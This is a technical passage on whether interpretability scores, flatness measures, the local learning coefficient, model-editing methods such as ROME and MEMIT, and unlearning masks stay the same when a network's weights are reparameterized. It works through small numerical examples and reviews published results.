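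The length of a given path does not depend on the coordinates, but the simplified score does. For example, if the Fisher matrix is diag(9, 1) and the weights are (1, 0), the scores are 3 and 0. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees makes both weights about 0.71 and both diagonal entries 5, so both scores become about 1.58.

Computing the exact distance would not solve this problem. In an attention head with at least two value coordinates, a rotation can bring any chosen value weight to exactly zero without changing the outputs. The path traced by this rotation has zero Fisher length, so the exact distance is zero for every such weight. The score therefore needs the assumption that only one weight moves, and not just to simplify the computation.

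The simplified score still worked well on small image classifiers that nobody had rescaled. When Berman and colleagues used it to remove 60% of the weights from a fully connected network for CIFAR-10, the network kept 97% of its original accuracy without retraining, compared with 50% when they pruned by magnitude. Fisher information alone did worse than magnitude in three of their four combinations of network and dataset, so the improvement came from combining the two.

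### Decomposing the weights into components

The product ωᵀv can be computed for any direction v in weight space, not just for the weights of a neuron or head. Parameter decomposition uses this freedom to write all of a network's weights as a sum of components, each a full set of weights, such that only a few components matter on any given input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method trains components to add up to the original weights and keeps only the most highly attributed ones active on each example. The attribution is computed by taking the dot product of the component with the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In the network a · relu(b · x) with (a, b) = (2, 3) and input 1, the gradient is (3, 2), so the component (2, 0) has an attribution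 of 6. At the equivalent point (0.2, 30), the gradient is (30, 0.2) and the corresponding component is (0.2, 0), so the attribution is still 6.

That makes the attribution invariant, but training also has to find corresponding components in both networks. Suppose training penalizes the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. A 10% error in both weights gives a penalty of 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 in the first network and 0.02² + 3² = 9.0004 in the second. Rotations preserve this penalty, but the rescaling makes it depend mostly on the error in b. Complexity penalties also differ in which changes preserve them. A component's rank stays the same under any invertible change of basis, but only rotations preserve a penalty on the size of its singular values.

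Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a method that needs less computation, is less sensitive to its settings and is better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models. It uses pieces of rank 1 and learns a function that predicts which pieces matter on each input. Having rank 1 is an invariant property, but requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights can still bring back the dependence on scale. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* also describes an alternative, local loss landscape decomposition, which reconstructs each example's gradients. A squared error on gradients has the opposite bias, because rescaling makes the gradient small where the weight is large.

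*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends parameter decomposition with a method called VPD and describes the components as another set of coordinates for the model's weights. These coordinates don't have to line up with individual weights or neurons, which removes one arbitrary choice. To test directly whether the components depend on the original parameterization, researchers could decompose a model before and after an exact rescaling and compare the results.

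### Scoring what equivalent weights share

Some objects are already the same for all equivalent weights, so any score computed from them is too. For a head with RoPE, the product QᵀRK at each distance is such an object under changes inside the head. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses it to measure how strongly a head's attention scores can depend on position. The measure, ρ, is the average of

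‖QᵀRK − QᵀK‖² / ‖QᵀK‖²

over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If ρ is zero, the head's scores do not depend on position at any of those distances, whatever the input.

Bento computed ρ from the weights alone and compared it with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head on repeated random sequences. Across four models with 135 million to 7 billion weights, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ. A low ρ makes sense for induction heads because they match content rather than position, but many other heads also have low ρ. Bento stresses that ρ measures capacity, so a head with a high value may still ignore position on a given input.

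Two kinds of change can still affect ρ without changing the model's function. Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores does not change the softmax attention pattern, but Bento notes that it can change ρ. Folding the gains of the preceding normalization into Q and K also changes the entries of their product. Comparisons between models therefore need a fixed convention for where the gains go.

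Kim constructs an invariant gradient score in a similar way. If the loss depends on B and A only through M = BA, it has a gradient Z with respect to M. When M has rank r, small changes to B and A keep its rank at r, so M can move only in certain directions. The score is the length of the part of Z that lies along those directions:

‖P_B Z + Z P_A − P_B Z P_A‖.

Here P_B projects onto the column space of B, and P_A projects onto the row space of A. These spaces stay the same when an invertible matrix mixes the columns of B and its inverse mixes the rows of A. The score can be computed from the ordinary gradients of B and A, without forming Z. Both B and A must have full rank, because the set of rank-r matrices is not smooth where the rank drops.

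The score applies to the product as a whole, so we can use it to compare two heads or two LoRA adapters, but not to rank the r parts inside an adapter.

### Flatness with an explicit metric

To correct a measure of flatness, Kristiadi and colleagues multiply the Hessian H by the inverse of the metric, written as a matrix G. If a renaming of the coordinates turns H into JᵀHJ, it also turns G into JᵀGJ. Then

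G⁻¹H becomes J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J,

which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant as G⁻¹H.

The sharp minimum at (10, 0.1) shows how this works. The loss was (θ₁θ₂ − 1)²/2, and the Hessian had a trace of 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Suppose that (10, 0.1) is just a new name for (1, 1), with the first coordinate in units a tenth as large and the second in units ten times as large. A step of 1 in the first new coordinate is then a step of 0.1 in the old one, with a squared length of 0.01. A step of 1 in the second is an old step of 10, with a squared length of 100. The metric is therefore G = diag(0.01, 100), and

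G⁻¹H = [[1, 100], [0.01, 1]].

Its trace is 2 and its eigenvalues are 0 and 2, exactly as at (1, 1).

This calculation relies on knowing that the metric was the identity at (1, 1). If we start instead with the identity at (10, 0.1) and convert back, the metric at (1, 1) is diag(100, 0.01) and the trace there is 100.01. Both calculations are consistent, but they give different flatness values for the same network. Two weight files that compute the same function do not show which one should have the identity metric, so the method cannot correct for symmetries.

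Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm can supply the metric. Ordinary gradient descent implies the identity metric, while Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, implies a different one. With that metric, Adam's minima are much sharper than those of gradient descent. Flatness then depends on both the function and the training method.

### Relative flatness

Another option is to compute the metric from the weights by a rule that already accounts for rescaling. For example, G = diag(1/θ₁², 1/θ₂²) measures each step relative to the size of the weight. G is the identity at (1, 1) and diag(0.01, 100) at (10, 0.1), so the trace is 2 at both points, and computing it doesn't require knowing where the weights came from.

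In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to whole layers. They multiply the largest eigenvalue or the trace of a layer's Hessian by the squared norm of the layer's weights. The result is invariant if the whole layer is rescaled by one factor, but not if each neuron is rescaled by its own factor. A second measure, wᵀHw for the weights w of one neuron, is invariant in both cases. They trained many copies of a small image network and then rescaled whole layers by random factors between 5 and 25. The rescaling did not change the correlation between their layer measures and generalization, but the correlation for the raw Hessian measures became very weak.

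Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, replaced the layer measure with relative flatness:

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · trace(Hₛₜ).

The sum runs over all pairs of neurons s and t in the layer, including each neuron with itself. wₛ contains the weights into neuron s, and Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives with respect to one weight into s and one into t. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum.

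A layer multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix w. Changing w to w + wA has the same effect as changing φ to φ + Aφ, because both give wφ + wAφ. Relative flatness therefore measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the features, scaled to the features' size.

Rescaling a single input feature still changes κ, because A can mix features, which makes their relative sizes matter. To remove this dependence, the 2020 paper first divides each feature by its spread over the training sample. The theorem calls this spread the variance, but the rescaling factor cancels only if it is the standard deviation.

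This also suggests that flatness should predict generalization only when new examples lie close to training examples in feature space and small changes to the features do not change the correct label. The correlation disappeared in artificial data that violated the second condition. For 110 trained copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, relative flatness correlated with generalization more strongly than the four alternatives tested. The Fisher–Rao norm, θᵀFθ, had the weakest correlation, even though it was the only other invariant measure tested. Relative flatness is not always reliable, since Mason-Williams and colleagues found higher values in the networks that generalized best.

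### Sharpness among functions

A more general approach treats each set of equivalent weights as a single point and measures flatness in the resulting space, called the quotient. In the two-weight example, each point is a value of the product m = θ₁θ₂, so moving along the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 counts as no movement.

Geodesic sharpness adapts the worst-case measure by replacing straight-line distance with distance along shortest paths under a metric that respects the symmetry. Under the relative metric, these paths are straight lines in log θ₁ and log θ₂, so no weight can reach zero in a finite distance. Within a distance of 0.1 from a minimum, the product can rise to at most e^(0.1·√2), or about 1.152. The highest loss is therefore about 0.0115 around every equivalent minimum, whereas the straight-line version gave 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

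Transformers have more symmetries than rescaling, so they need a metric that is also invariant under changes of basis inside heads. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes recent arguments for quotient constructions in transformers on these grounds. The paper's theorem covers only regular regions, where every element of the symmetry group except the identity changes the weights. It therefore doesn't cover heads whose matrices lack full rank, where some changes of basis leave the weights unchanged.

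*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness by the Hessian on the quotient. When the network fits its training data exactly, the trace of this Hessian equals the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, measured in the quotient and averaged over the examples. The definition assumes a fixed metric, which symmetry does not determine. If the two-weight network has to output 3 instead of 1, the loss is (m − 3)²/2. Its curvature at the minimum is 1 if we measure steps in m, and 9 if we measure them relative to m. Both values are the same for all equivalent weights. But the original network has curvature 1 by either measure, so the new network is equally flat by the first measure and sharper by the second.

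The Fisher matrix F seems a good metric because it depends on the outputs. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it also transforms automatically when the coordinates change, although its diagonal does so only if the change acts on each weight separately. However, F has no inverse because of the zero-length directions that Dinh and colleagues pointed out.

A common remedy, called damping, adds a constant to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. In the two-weight example with target 1, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian at every minimum, given unit noise in the outputs. With a damping constant of 1, the trace of (F + I)⁻¹H is 0.667 at (1, 1) and 0.990 at (10, 0.1), so damping destroys the invariance. Leaving out the zero-length direction instead of damping gives a trace of 1 at every minimum. More generally, whenever the two matrices are equal, the trace computed this way equals the number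 of directions that affect the outputs.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its local learning coefficient generalizes the count of directions that affect the outputs. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the coefficient:

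λ = lim ε · d/dε log V(ε), as ε goes to 0.

For the loss θ², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so its width is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. For θ⁴, λ is 1/4. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss is quadratic in every other direction, λ is half the number of those directions. At each point on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, only one direction affects the loss, so λ is 1/2 everywhere on the curve.

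The coefficient λ can also count directions in cases where the Hessian fails to. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂² at (0, 0), where λ is 1/2. Changing both weights together raises the loss, but the Hessian is zero, as it would be if neither weight affected the loss.

λ is invariant because it is an exponent. Rescaling two layers of different sizes multiplies every volume by a constant k, which adds log k to log V(ε) and disappears when we take the derivative. A smooth renaming distorts volume by different amounts at different points, but close to the minimum those amounts stay between two positive constants, which cannot change the exponent. The coefficient therefore survives both of the arguments that Dinh and colleagues made against flatness. It also avoids the problem of infinite volume, since it looks only at a small neighbourhood of one minimum.

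Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights around the trained ones. The sampler is more likely to choose weights with low loss, and a penalty on the squared distance from the trained weights keeps it nearby. That distance depends on the coordinates. If we treat the two-weight loss as quadratic near each minimum, the penalty has the same effect as damping. When the penalty is as strong as the damping constant of 1, the estimate is half the damped trace. This gives 0.333 at (1, 1) and 0.495 at (10, 0.1), although the true value is 0.5 at both points. A weaker penalty reduces the difference but may let the sampler move away from the minimum. The size of the sampler's random steps also depends on the coordinates.

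A researcher can use λ for localization by letting only some weights vary and holding the others fixed. The result does not depend on the parameterization if function-preserving changes map the set of chosen weights to itself, as changes inside a head do when the set includes all of that head's weights. But it can change when the researcher varies single coordinates that a rotation can mix. For example, suppose the loss is x² and y has no effect. Varying x alone gives λ = 1/2, and varying y alone gives λ = 0. After a 45-degree rotation, the loss is (u + v)²/2, and varying either coordinate alone gives λ = 1/2.

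Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues list further obstacles to using λ for interpretability. Different functions can have the same average loss, trained networks are often not at a minimum, and the limit ignores changes that preserve the function only approximately. They replace the training loss with the average squared difference between the new and original outputs, which makes the trained weights a minimum by construction. They also keep ε finite instead of taking the limit.

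The exponent can depend on the choice of ε. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, the exponent is close to 1/4 when ε is far above 0.0001 and close to 1/2 when ε is far below that. How to choose ε remains an open problem.

### Invariant scores can disagree

The two neurons from the previous section show that invariance does not determine which part matters more. The neurons were (2, 1) and (1, 1), their total output for the input 1 was 3, and the target was 2. None of the scores in the table changes when we rescale either neuron.

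| Score | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when removed | 2 | 1 |
| Drop in loss when removed | 0 | 0.5 |
| Squared gradient norm after balancing | 4 | 2 |
| Weight norm × gradient norm, combined | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Gradient length for the product | 1 | 1 |

Three scores rank the first neuron higher, one ranks the second higher, and the last gives a tie. The last score ties them because it measures the effect of changing either neuron's slope by the same small amount, regardless of how large the slope already is. Whether any of these scores is the right one depends on which change to the neuron the localization claim is about.

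Researchers who use an invariant score may also have to make less specific claims. Such a score cannot rank value coordinates, parts of a LoRA adapter or coordinates of the residual stream unless another rule fixes a basis. The singular value decomposition fixes one by the size of the singular values, while the Interaction Basis uses activity on a dataset and the effect of that activity on the outputs. These rules can select different parts of the same network, so a claim about "the most important direction" has to include the rule that defined it.

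## Model editing and the choice of layer

Model editing changes a few weights of a trained network so that it gives a new answer to a question, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. A common approach, called locate-then-edit, first searches for the layers that hold the fact and then changes weights there. Changes of parameterization undermine many claims about parts smaller than a layer. The claim that a fact is in layer 6 avoids this problem, because no known function-preserving change moves computation from one transformer layer to another. But the layers where researchers can detect a fact are a poor guide to where editing it works best.

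### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a way of finding these layers called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The clean run records every internal vector and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes the right answer less likely.
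3. The last run adds the same noise but overwrites one vector, at one layer and one token, with its value from the clean run.

The vector's indirect effect is the probability of the right answer in the last run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream to its noise-free value at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so the paper restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, this raised the probability by up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. The paper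 concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name. But a window of ten layers covers a fifth of the network, so this evidence doesn't single out one layer.

Causal tracing restores whole vectors, which rotate along with the residual stream, so it passes the invariance test for the same reason that deleting a whole layer does.

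The choice of coordinates could affect the result only through the noise. Meng and colleagues used spherical noise, which has the same normal distribution in every direction, so a rotation doesn't change its average effect. They also set its size to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the result survives multiplying everything written to the stream by a constant, a change that normalization cancels and that leaves the model's function the same. They also tried noise drawn uniformly and independently for each coordinate, which fills a cube and so is changed by rotation. They could still trace facts, but the effects were smaller. The shape of the noise may not be the reason, because this noise was also weaker. The cube extended three of the embeddings' standard deviations in each direction, so the noise's standard deviation was only 1.7 times theirs.

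### Rewriting one fact or thousands

Meng and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing, to test whether the middle MLPs store facts. ROME treats an MLP's down matrix W as a memory. The activity of the MLP's neurons is a key k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. An edit has three steps:

1. Compute the key by averaging the neurons' activity at the last token of the subject over several short texts that end with the subject.
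2. Use gradient descent to find a target value v that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change W so that it maps k to v and changes the values of other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. If the columns of K are the other keys and C = KKᵀ, the edited matrix is

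W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The vector Λ points from the old value towards the new one. C describes which patterns of activity are common, and ROME estimates it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

Meng and colleagues built a dataset of false facts, CounterFact, and inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one for 100.0% of the prompts used in the edits and 96.4% of their paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, where the old answer was still correct, it was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing.

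ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts with a method called MEMIT. The new keys become the columns of a matrix K₁, the differences between their target and current values become the columns of R, and the update is

RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that controls how strongly the update protects existing knowledge. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MEMIT spreads the change over layers 3 to 8. It first finds a target for the residual stream at layer 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% when ROME inserted the same facts one after another.

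### Where coordinates can affect an edit

The update in ROME's last step is equivariant. Suppose a change of basis turns every key k into Ak. The down matrix becomes WA⁻¹, and C becomes ACAᵀ. Then

C⁻¹k becomes (ACAᵀ)⁻¹Ak = (Aᵀ)⁻¹C⁻¹k.

The factors of A cancel in both Wk and kᵀC⁻¹k, so Λ stays the same. The update becomes Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀA⁻¹, which is the old update multiplied by A⁻¹. The new edited matrix is therefore the old one multiplied by A⁻¹, and the two edited networks compute the same function.

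This holds for any invertible A, although the known symmetries of an MLP only reorder and rescale its neurons. If a rotation U of the residual stream turns W into UW and v into Uv, the update is also multiplied by U. MEMIT's update is equivariant by the same algebra.

This result depends on the matrix C. Suppose an MLP has two neurons and one output, with W = (1, 1), k = (1, 1), v = 3 and C = diag(1, 4). ROME's update is (0.8, 0.2). If we make the second neuron's activity ten times larger and divide its output weight by ten, the key becomes (1, 10), W becomes (1, 0.1) and C becomes diag(1, 400). The update is then (0.8, 0.02), which has the same effect as before. Without C, the method would make the smallest possible change to W, which is (0.5, 0.5) in the first network and about (0.01, 0.1) in the second. For an input that activates only the first neuron, at strength 1, the edit would then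 raise the output by 0.5 in the first network and about 0.01 in the second.

Constrained fine-tuning, one of the methods that Meng and colleagues compared with ROME, does depend on coordinates. It trains one layer's down matrix on the new fact but keeps every weight within a fixed distance of its old value, such as 0.0005 in GPT-2 XL. In the network a · relu(b · x), setting (a, b) to (2, 3) or (0.2, 30) gives the same function. If each weight can move by at most 0.1, however, the slope can range from 5.51 to 6.51 starting from the first pair and from 2.99 to 9.03 starting from the second. GPT-2 XL's neurons can't be rescaled this way because it uses GELU, but rotating the residual stream also changes which updates the limit allows. For example, a change of (0.1, 0.1) is within a limit of 0.1, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into (0, 0.14), which exceeds the limit.

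The search for the target value v is equivariant only in part. ROME penalizes the change δ to the MLP's output by an amount proportional to

‖δ‖ / ‖v₀‖²,

where v₀ is the original output. A rotation preserves both lengths. But if we multiply the stream by 10, δ and v₀ both grow tenfold and the penalty falls to a tenth of its old size. Squaring the numerator as well would avoid this.

MEMIT also limits the length of its change to the residual stream to a fraction of the stream's own length. Rotating the stream and the change together, or scaling both by the same factor, doesn't affect this fraction. The limit is 0.75 in GPT-J and 0.3 in the larger GPT-NeoX, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 0.9 for a LLaMA model. In models with LayerNorm, however, adding a large constant to every coordinate of the embeddings loosens the limit. LayerNorm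 subtracts the constant before any layer reads the stream, so the outputs stay the same, but the stream becomes longer and the same fraction allows a larger change.

The v that ROME finds also depends on the basis of the residual stream, because ROME searches for v with the Adam algorithm. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by about the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. For a gradient of (3, 1) and a step size of 0.5, the step is (−0.5, −0.5). If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, take the step and rotate back, we get (−0.71, 0), which points in a different direction.

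| Part of the method | Rotating the stream | Multiplying the stream by c | Rescaling MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical noise, scaled to the embeddings | Same on average | Same | Same |
| Restoring a whole vector | Same | Same | Same |
| ROME and MEMIT updates, once targets are chosen | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| ROME's penalty on the target | Same | Divided by c | Same |
| Adam's search for the target | Can change | Can change | Same |
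| Limit on the change to each weight | Can change | Can change | Can change |

### Tracing results and edit success, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues reported that ROME's edits generalized best around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, close to where tracing effects peaked. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues found that editing late layers worked considerably worse than editing the layers that tracing identified. Both comparisons average over many facts. If tracing shows where a model stores each fact, it should also predict which facts are easiest to edit at a given layer.

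Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured an edit's success by

(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability),

where both probabilities are those of the new answer. For the same fact and layer, they also measured how much of the probability lost to noise came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers.

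At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. With the layers pooled, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success and the tracing result explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look because ROME works so well. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% presumably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others.

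Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two versions of constrained fine-tuning, and the result held where edits succeeded less consistently. They varied the goal of the edit too, for example by strengthening a correct answer or making it less likely. Across all combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Their conclusions also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and measures of success based on paraphrases and similar subjects.

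The clearest positive relationship appeared in fine-tuning the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing. Even there, tracing and layer together explained only about 3% more of the variance than layer alone.

Choosing different coordinates would not create the missing correlation between tracing results and editing success. A rotated copy of GPT-J would give the same tracing results on average, and ROME would make equivalent updates for equivalent targets. Adam could find a different target, but ROME scores highly at almost every layer, which limits how much a different target could affect its success. The scores for constrained fine-tuning could change more, but they support the same conclusion as ROME's scores.

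### Several layers can change the same answer

A simpler explanation is that the site where we can restore information may not be the only or best place to change it. Suppose two layers add 4 and 1 to the residual stream and a later layer reads the total, 5. Restoring the first layer's output after corruption has the larger effect, so tracing identifies that layer. But if we want the total to be 7, we can add 2 to the output of either layer. The tracing result is correct and passes the invariance test, but we can't tell from it which layer to edit.

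Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer could then override what other layers contribute. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

The best layer also depends on the editing method, even among methods that change the same kind of matrix to insert the same kind of fact. Meng and colleagues tried different layers of GPT-J on 50 facts and chose layer 21 for ordinary fine-tuning and layer 0 for constrained fine-tuning, counting from 0. ROME's default for the same model is layer 5, which Hase and colleagues call layer 6 because they count from 1.

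Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, asked how the best layers to adapt depend on what a model has to learn. They trained LoRA adapters in an early, middle or late quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, or in all of them. They measured whether the model learned the new behaviour, applied it in new situations, and avoided it on similar prompts where it would be wrong.

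For a made-up word with a familiar meaning, the early adapter reached 97.2% accuracy on direct questions and paraphrases, compared with 99.7% for the full adapter, which covered all layers. The early adapter correctly held back in 68.0% of cases, compared with 39.7% for the full adapter. But its accuracy in new situations was 44.3 percentage points lower than the full adapter's 84.9%. The best location therefore depends on which of these results matters most.

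Of the three locations tested, late layers worked best for facts and early layers did poorly, although ROME and MEMIT successfully edit GPT-J in the first third of its layers. The models differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other. Most of the patterns remained when every adapter had about the same number of trainable weights, which suggests that they come from location more than from capacity.

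### Random attention heads can work as well as located ones

Comparing sites fairly requires a good edit at each one. Wang and Veitch showed how much this matters in a study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They followed an existing method that trains a simple classifier on each head's activity to distinguish true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and adds a fixed vector to each one's output. Each vector points from the head's average activity for false answers towards its average for true ones.

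With this method, the selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads. Wang and Veitch suspected that the test favoured the selected heads, because the same activity determined both the choice of heads and the edit. If a head's activity separates true and false answers poorly, the vector computed from it will be poor, even if some other vector would work well for that head.

They therefore trained an edit for each set of heads. It adds

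⟨a, o⟩ · Wb

to the residual stream, where o is the combined output of the layer's heads, W is the layer's output matrix, and a and b are learned vectors. Setting b to zero outside the chosen heads confines the edit to them. Training made true answers more likely relative to false ones. A separate language model then judged whether the edited model's answers were truthful and informative.

The trained edits at the 16 selected heads did about as well as the same training without any restriction on heads. Edits at random heads often did equally well, so this result is not strong evidence of localization. Wang and Veitch then sampled 24 heads one at a time and found five that matched the unrestricted result on their own, though none of the five had an accurate classifier. The selected heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives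 to fixed answers instead of what it writes.

This does not depend on the choice of coordinates either. An invertible change to a head's value coordinates alters the numbers in a and b but not the set of possible edits, so the best edit has the same effect. The simpler method is less robust because stretching those coordinates unequally can change the strength of its fixed vector, though not the direction in which it moves the residual stream.

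### Single facts and shared capabilities

Other researchers have attributed facts to individual neurons. Dai and colleagues introduced the knowledge-neurons method, which scores each neuron by raising its activity gradually from zero to its normal value h and adding up the gradients of the right answer's probability P along the way:

score = h · ∫₀¹ P′(αh) dα = P(h) − P(0).

Only one neuron changes at a time, so the integral equals the drop in probability when we set that neuron to zero. The score therefore stays the same when we rescale neurons or rotate the residual stream.

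*Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the knowledge-neuron method, causal tracing and a third method that looks for chains of connected components locate a fact in the same parts of GPT-J when the fact is reworded. The test used 1,000 CounterFact facts, each reworded four times. The highest average overlap was 37.3%, which the paper's introduction attributes to causal tracing but its results section attributes to knowledge neurons.

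Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts cannot be localized, but the overlap between wordings doesn't establish this for knowledge neurons. The method finds about 15 neurons per prompt out of hundreds of thousands, and two random sets of that size would almost never share a neuron. Even the introduction's lower figure of 27.5% therefore indicates that some neurons are involved across wordings.

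The interventions by Huang and colleagues are more damaging to the claim. Doubling the activity of the located neurons raised the probability of the right answer in 85.1% of cases, compared with 72.3% for the same number of random neurons. Setting the located neurons to zero lowered the probability in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random ones. These percentages measure how often the probability moved in the expected direction, not how far, so the located neurons could still have larger effects. Huang and colleagues also found that ROME worked about as well at other layers as at its default, which agrees with Hase and colleagues.

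They had more success with capabilities. They looked for neurons that matter across many problems of the same type, and report an overlap of 96.42% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They conclude from tests across datasets that these neurons support a general capability. But pooling many examples averages out the peculiarities of single prompts, so it would make the selection of neurons more stable even if facts and capabilities were equally localized. A fairer comparison would also pool many wordings of one fact.

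### Many edits in the same weights

Edits can also fail for reasons unrelated to location. Researchers who used ROME repeatedly found that a single edit could suddenly make a model repeat one word and lose its other abilities. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this to the released code. The published formula uses the same averaged key throughout, but the code replaced it in two places with k₀, the key for the original prompt alone:

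update = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀).

This formula is still equivariant, so the invariance test would not have revealed the error. The correct denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, is always positive, but the one in the original code, kᵀC⁻¹k₀, can come close to zero and make the update very large. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 62.4% of cases with the original code and 97.9% with the corrected code. Some of MEMIT's advantage over repeated ROME edits may therefore have come from this error.

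In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, both broke down after about 2,000 successive edits to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Editing remained effective when they inserted all 10,000 facts together. The results differed because of how each update accounted for earlier ones, so a failed sequence of edits is not evidence that the researchers chose the wrong layer. Liu and colleagues derived a sequential update that gives the same weights, apart from rounding errors, as editing all the facts so far at once.

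They explain the breakdown by bounding the Frobenius norm of the edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits when each update ignores earlier ones, and logarithmically when each update takes them into account in the usual way. With the new update, the bound stays constant. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, so rescaling its neurons can change this norm without changing the function the model computes. But a fixed rescaling can only multiply the norm by a factor between two positive constants, so it doesn't change whether the norm grows linearly or stays bounded.

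## Unlearning by selecting weights

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training data or knowledge without harming the model's other abilities, whereas editing replaces a fact. Typical targets are personal details, copyrighted text and dangerous information. The examples to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The usual ideal is a model trained from scratch on only the retain set, but this is too expensive for large models, so most methods change the existing model's weights.

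Many unlearning methods use a mask to change only the weights or neurons that matter most to the forget set. The mask has to pass the invariance test, and the change made inside it has to be equivariant.

### Three selection rules

The simplest rule uses the gradient. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, compute the gradient g of the loss on the forget set and select every weight for which

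|g| ≥ γ.

They use one threshold γ for the whole network, usually the median, so the mask contains half of the weights. They then train the selected weights to give random labels to the forget set and correct labels to the retain set. They tested this by making a ResNet-18 forget a random tenth of its CIFAR-10 training images. Across four measures of accuracy and privacy, the resulting network differed from a retrained one by an average of 1.15 percentage points, compared with 7.15 for random labelling without a mask.

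Selective synaptic dampening needs no further training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, compute each weight's diagonal Fisher entry twice, once on the forget set and once on all the training data. They select a weight if

F_forget > α · F_all

and multiply it by λ · F_all / F_forget, or by 1 if that factor is larger than 1. The constant α sets how specialized a weight must be, and λ sets how strongly the method shrinks it. Comparing the forget set with the retain set would be more natural, but F_all needs computing only once, and the two are nearly equal when the forget set is small.

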